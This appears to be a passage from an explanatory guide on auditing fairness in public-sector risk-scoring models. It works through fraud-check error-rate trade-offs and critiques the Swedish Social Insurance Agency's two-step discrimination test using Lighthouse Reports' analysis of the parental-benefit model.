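A limit has little effect unless something happens when the scheme exceeds it. The office should name the person who can suspend the scheme, the results that would oblige them to do so and the method that would replace the scheme. Balanced results on old records are not enough, as Amsterdam found when its fraud model's bias reversed in a live pilot. Process measures, such as waiting times and successful appeals, can also trigger a review.

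What would replace a scheme matters, because stopping it sends people back to whatever came before. Saleiro and colleagues compared a model for predicting which HIV patients would drop out of care with rules meant to mimic clinicians' judgement. Among patients whom the rules did not flag, 10% of men and 6.4% of women dropped out. With the model, the figures were 8.9% and 5.7%. They concluded that the model was less biased. The difference between men and women shrank from 3.6 percentage points to 3.2, but the ratio stayed at 1.56. The better argument for the model is that it missed fewer people of both sexes, which the ratio alone does not show.

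### The same questions for a fraud check

Suppose again that the 2,000 people are benefit claimants, the scheme looks for mistakes in their claims, and the 400 places are investigations. The worst error is now usually a needless investigation. The body learns the outcomes only for the people it selects, unless it also checks a random sample.

An official who is responsible for the investigators' time would choose Scheme 1, because its false discovery rate is the same in both groups. A claimants' adviser would object to its unequal false positive rates, which are 11% in group A and 3% in group B. Amsterdam chose a third measure, the false positive share.

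The body can equalise the false positive rates with 400 investigations by assigning 228 to A and 172 to B, which makes the rate 8.6% in each group. It then finds 298 mistakes instead of 320. The adviser might well hesitate, because the total number of people investigated needlessly rises from 80 to about 102.

A body running a fraud check can carry out fewer investigations than it has places for, which spares some people an investigation. A housing scheme lacks this option because an empty flat helps nobody. If the body kept its 100 investigations in B and cut those in A from 300 to 82, the false positive rate would be 3% in both groups and only 36 people would face a needless investigation. But it would find about 146 mistakes, less than half as many as before. Officials would disagree about whether that is too few, and the answer depends on how much money the mistakes cost and how much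 harm an investigation does.

Other answers carry over with small changes. The legal limits on separate cut-offs still apply. A body that trains its model on past investigations also has to check whether both groups were treated alike, since the records contain only the mistakes investigators looked for.

### The Swedish agency's two-step test

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency wrote a test of this kind for its own models after the inspectorate that supervises it had criticised the parental-benefit model. Lighthouse Reports obtained the document through a freedom-of-information request. The test works as follows:

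1. The agency compares each group's share of a random sample of claimants with its share of the people the model selects. The group fails if its share doubles, halves or moves by more than 30 percentage points. If it passes, the agency checks nothing further for that group.
2. For a group that fails, the agency compares its share of the people selected with its share of the people in whose claims investigators found mistakes. The group fails again if the two differ by more than ten percentage points.
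3. If a group fails both steps, a unit in the legal department decides whether the agency can use the model anyway.

The reporters applied the first two steps to the 2017 data. Only people with higher education failed step 1, because their share halved, and every group passed step 2. The agency would therefore have cleared a model that was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women as men and about 2.5 times as likely to select people of foreign background as people of Swedish background.

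The limits in step 1 explain most of this. Men made up 43.9% of the random sample, so the model would fail the test for men only if their share of investigations fell to 22%. Women would then make up 78% and be 2.8 times as likely as men to be selected. The result for income was closer to the limit, as people earning below the median were 2.97 times as likely to be selected as people earning above it. If half of claimants were on each side of the median, the model would fail at a ratio of three.

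The limits also depend on the size of the group, for no obvious reason. A group that makes up 10% of claimants fails once its members are 2.25 times as likely to be selected as everyone else. For a group that makes up 30%, the limit is 3.5 times. If people of foreign background are 2.5 times as likely to be selected as people of Swedish background, the result passes only if people of foreign background make up more than about a sixth of claimants.

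Step 2 is a version of equal precision, which can allow a large gap in selection if the investigations turn out to be justified. This is reasonable, and it resembles the legal requirement to justify a disadvantage once someone has shown it. But comparing shares makes the check very weak for small groups. Suppose a minority makes up 4% of claimants and 9% of the people investigated, and none of its members has made a mistake. The model fails step 1 because the group's share of investigations is more than double its share of claimants. In step 2, the group's share of mistakes is zero, only nine points below its share of investigations, so the agency would clear the model even though it was wrong about every member of the group it selected.

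The order of the steps is the problem for women. Their record of mistakes did not justify selecting them more often than men, but the agency would never have checked this because women had passed step 1.

Tighter limits would have helped only if they were applied to the right measure. Under the 80% rule, the model fails for all four characteristics the reporters examined (sex, background, education and income) if an auditor compares selection rates or false positive rates, but passes for all four on precision, with ratios from 0.93 to 1.20. Neither of the agency's steps measures how many people were investigated despite having made no mistake. The inspectorate had used a more demanding test, comparing each group's share of the mistakes in the random sample with its share of the mistakes the model found. By that test, the model put an unfair burden on women, people of foreign background, people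 without a degree and people on lower incomes.

The agency questioned whether the inspectorate's methods were accepted ways to test equal treatment. It could also argue that strict limits would send many chance differences to its lawyers, but chance cannot explain gaps as large as these. The agency confirmed that it uses the procedure but would not say how often or with what results, and the 2017 data predate it. The reporters' exercise therefore shows what the test would allow, not what the agency approved.

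The agency withdrew the parental-benefit model in 2025 but still uses risk profiles elsewhere. According to Försäkringskassan's *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026), a report to the government on its use of data and AI, the agency assesses the risk of discrimination before an AI system is used, wherever such a risk could arise. The report does not give the measures or limits the agency applies. It also describes a pilot targeting the 8% who, by the agency's analysis, account for 80% of deliberate wrong payments. The pilot has led to more repayment claims and a higher share of police reports than the agency's ordinary leads. These results measure yield, as precision does, and do not show how often the new profile selects people who have done nothing wrong.
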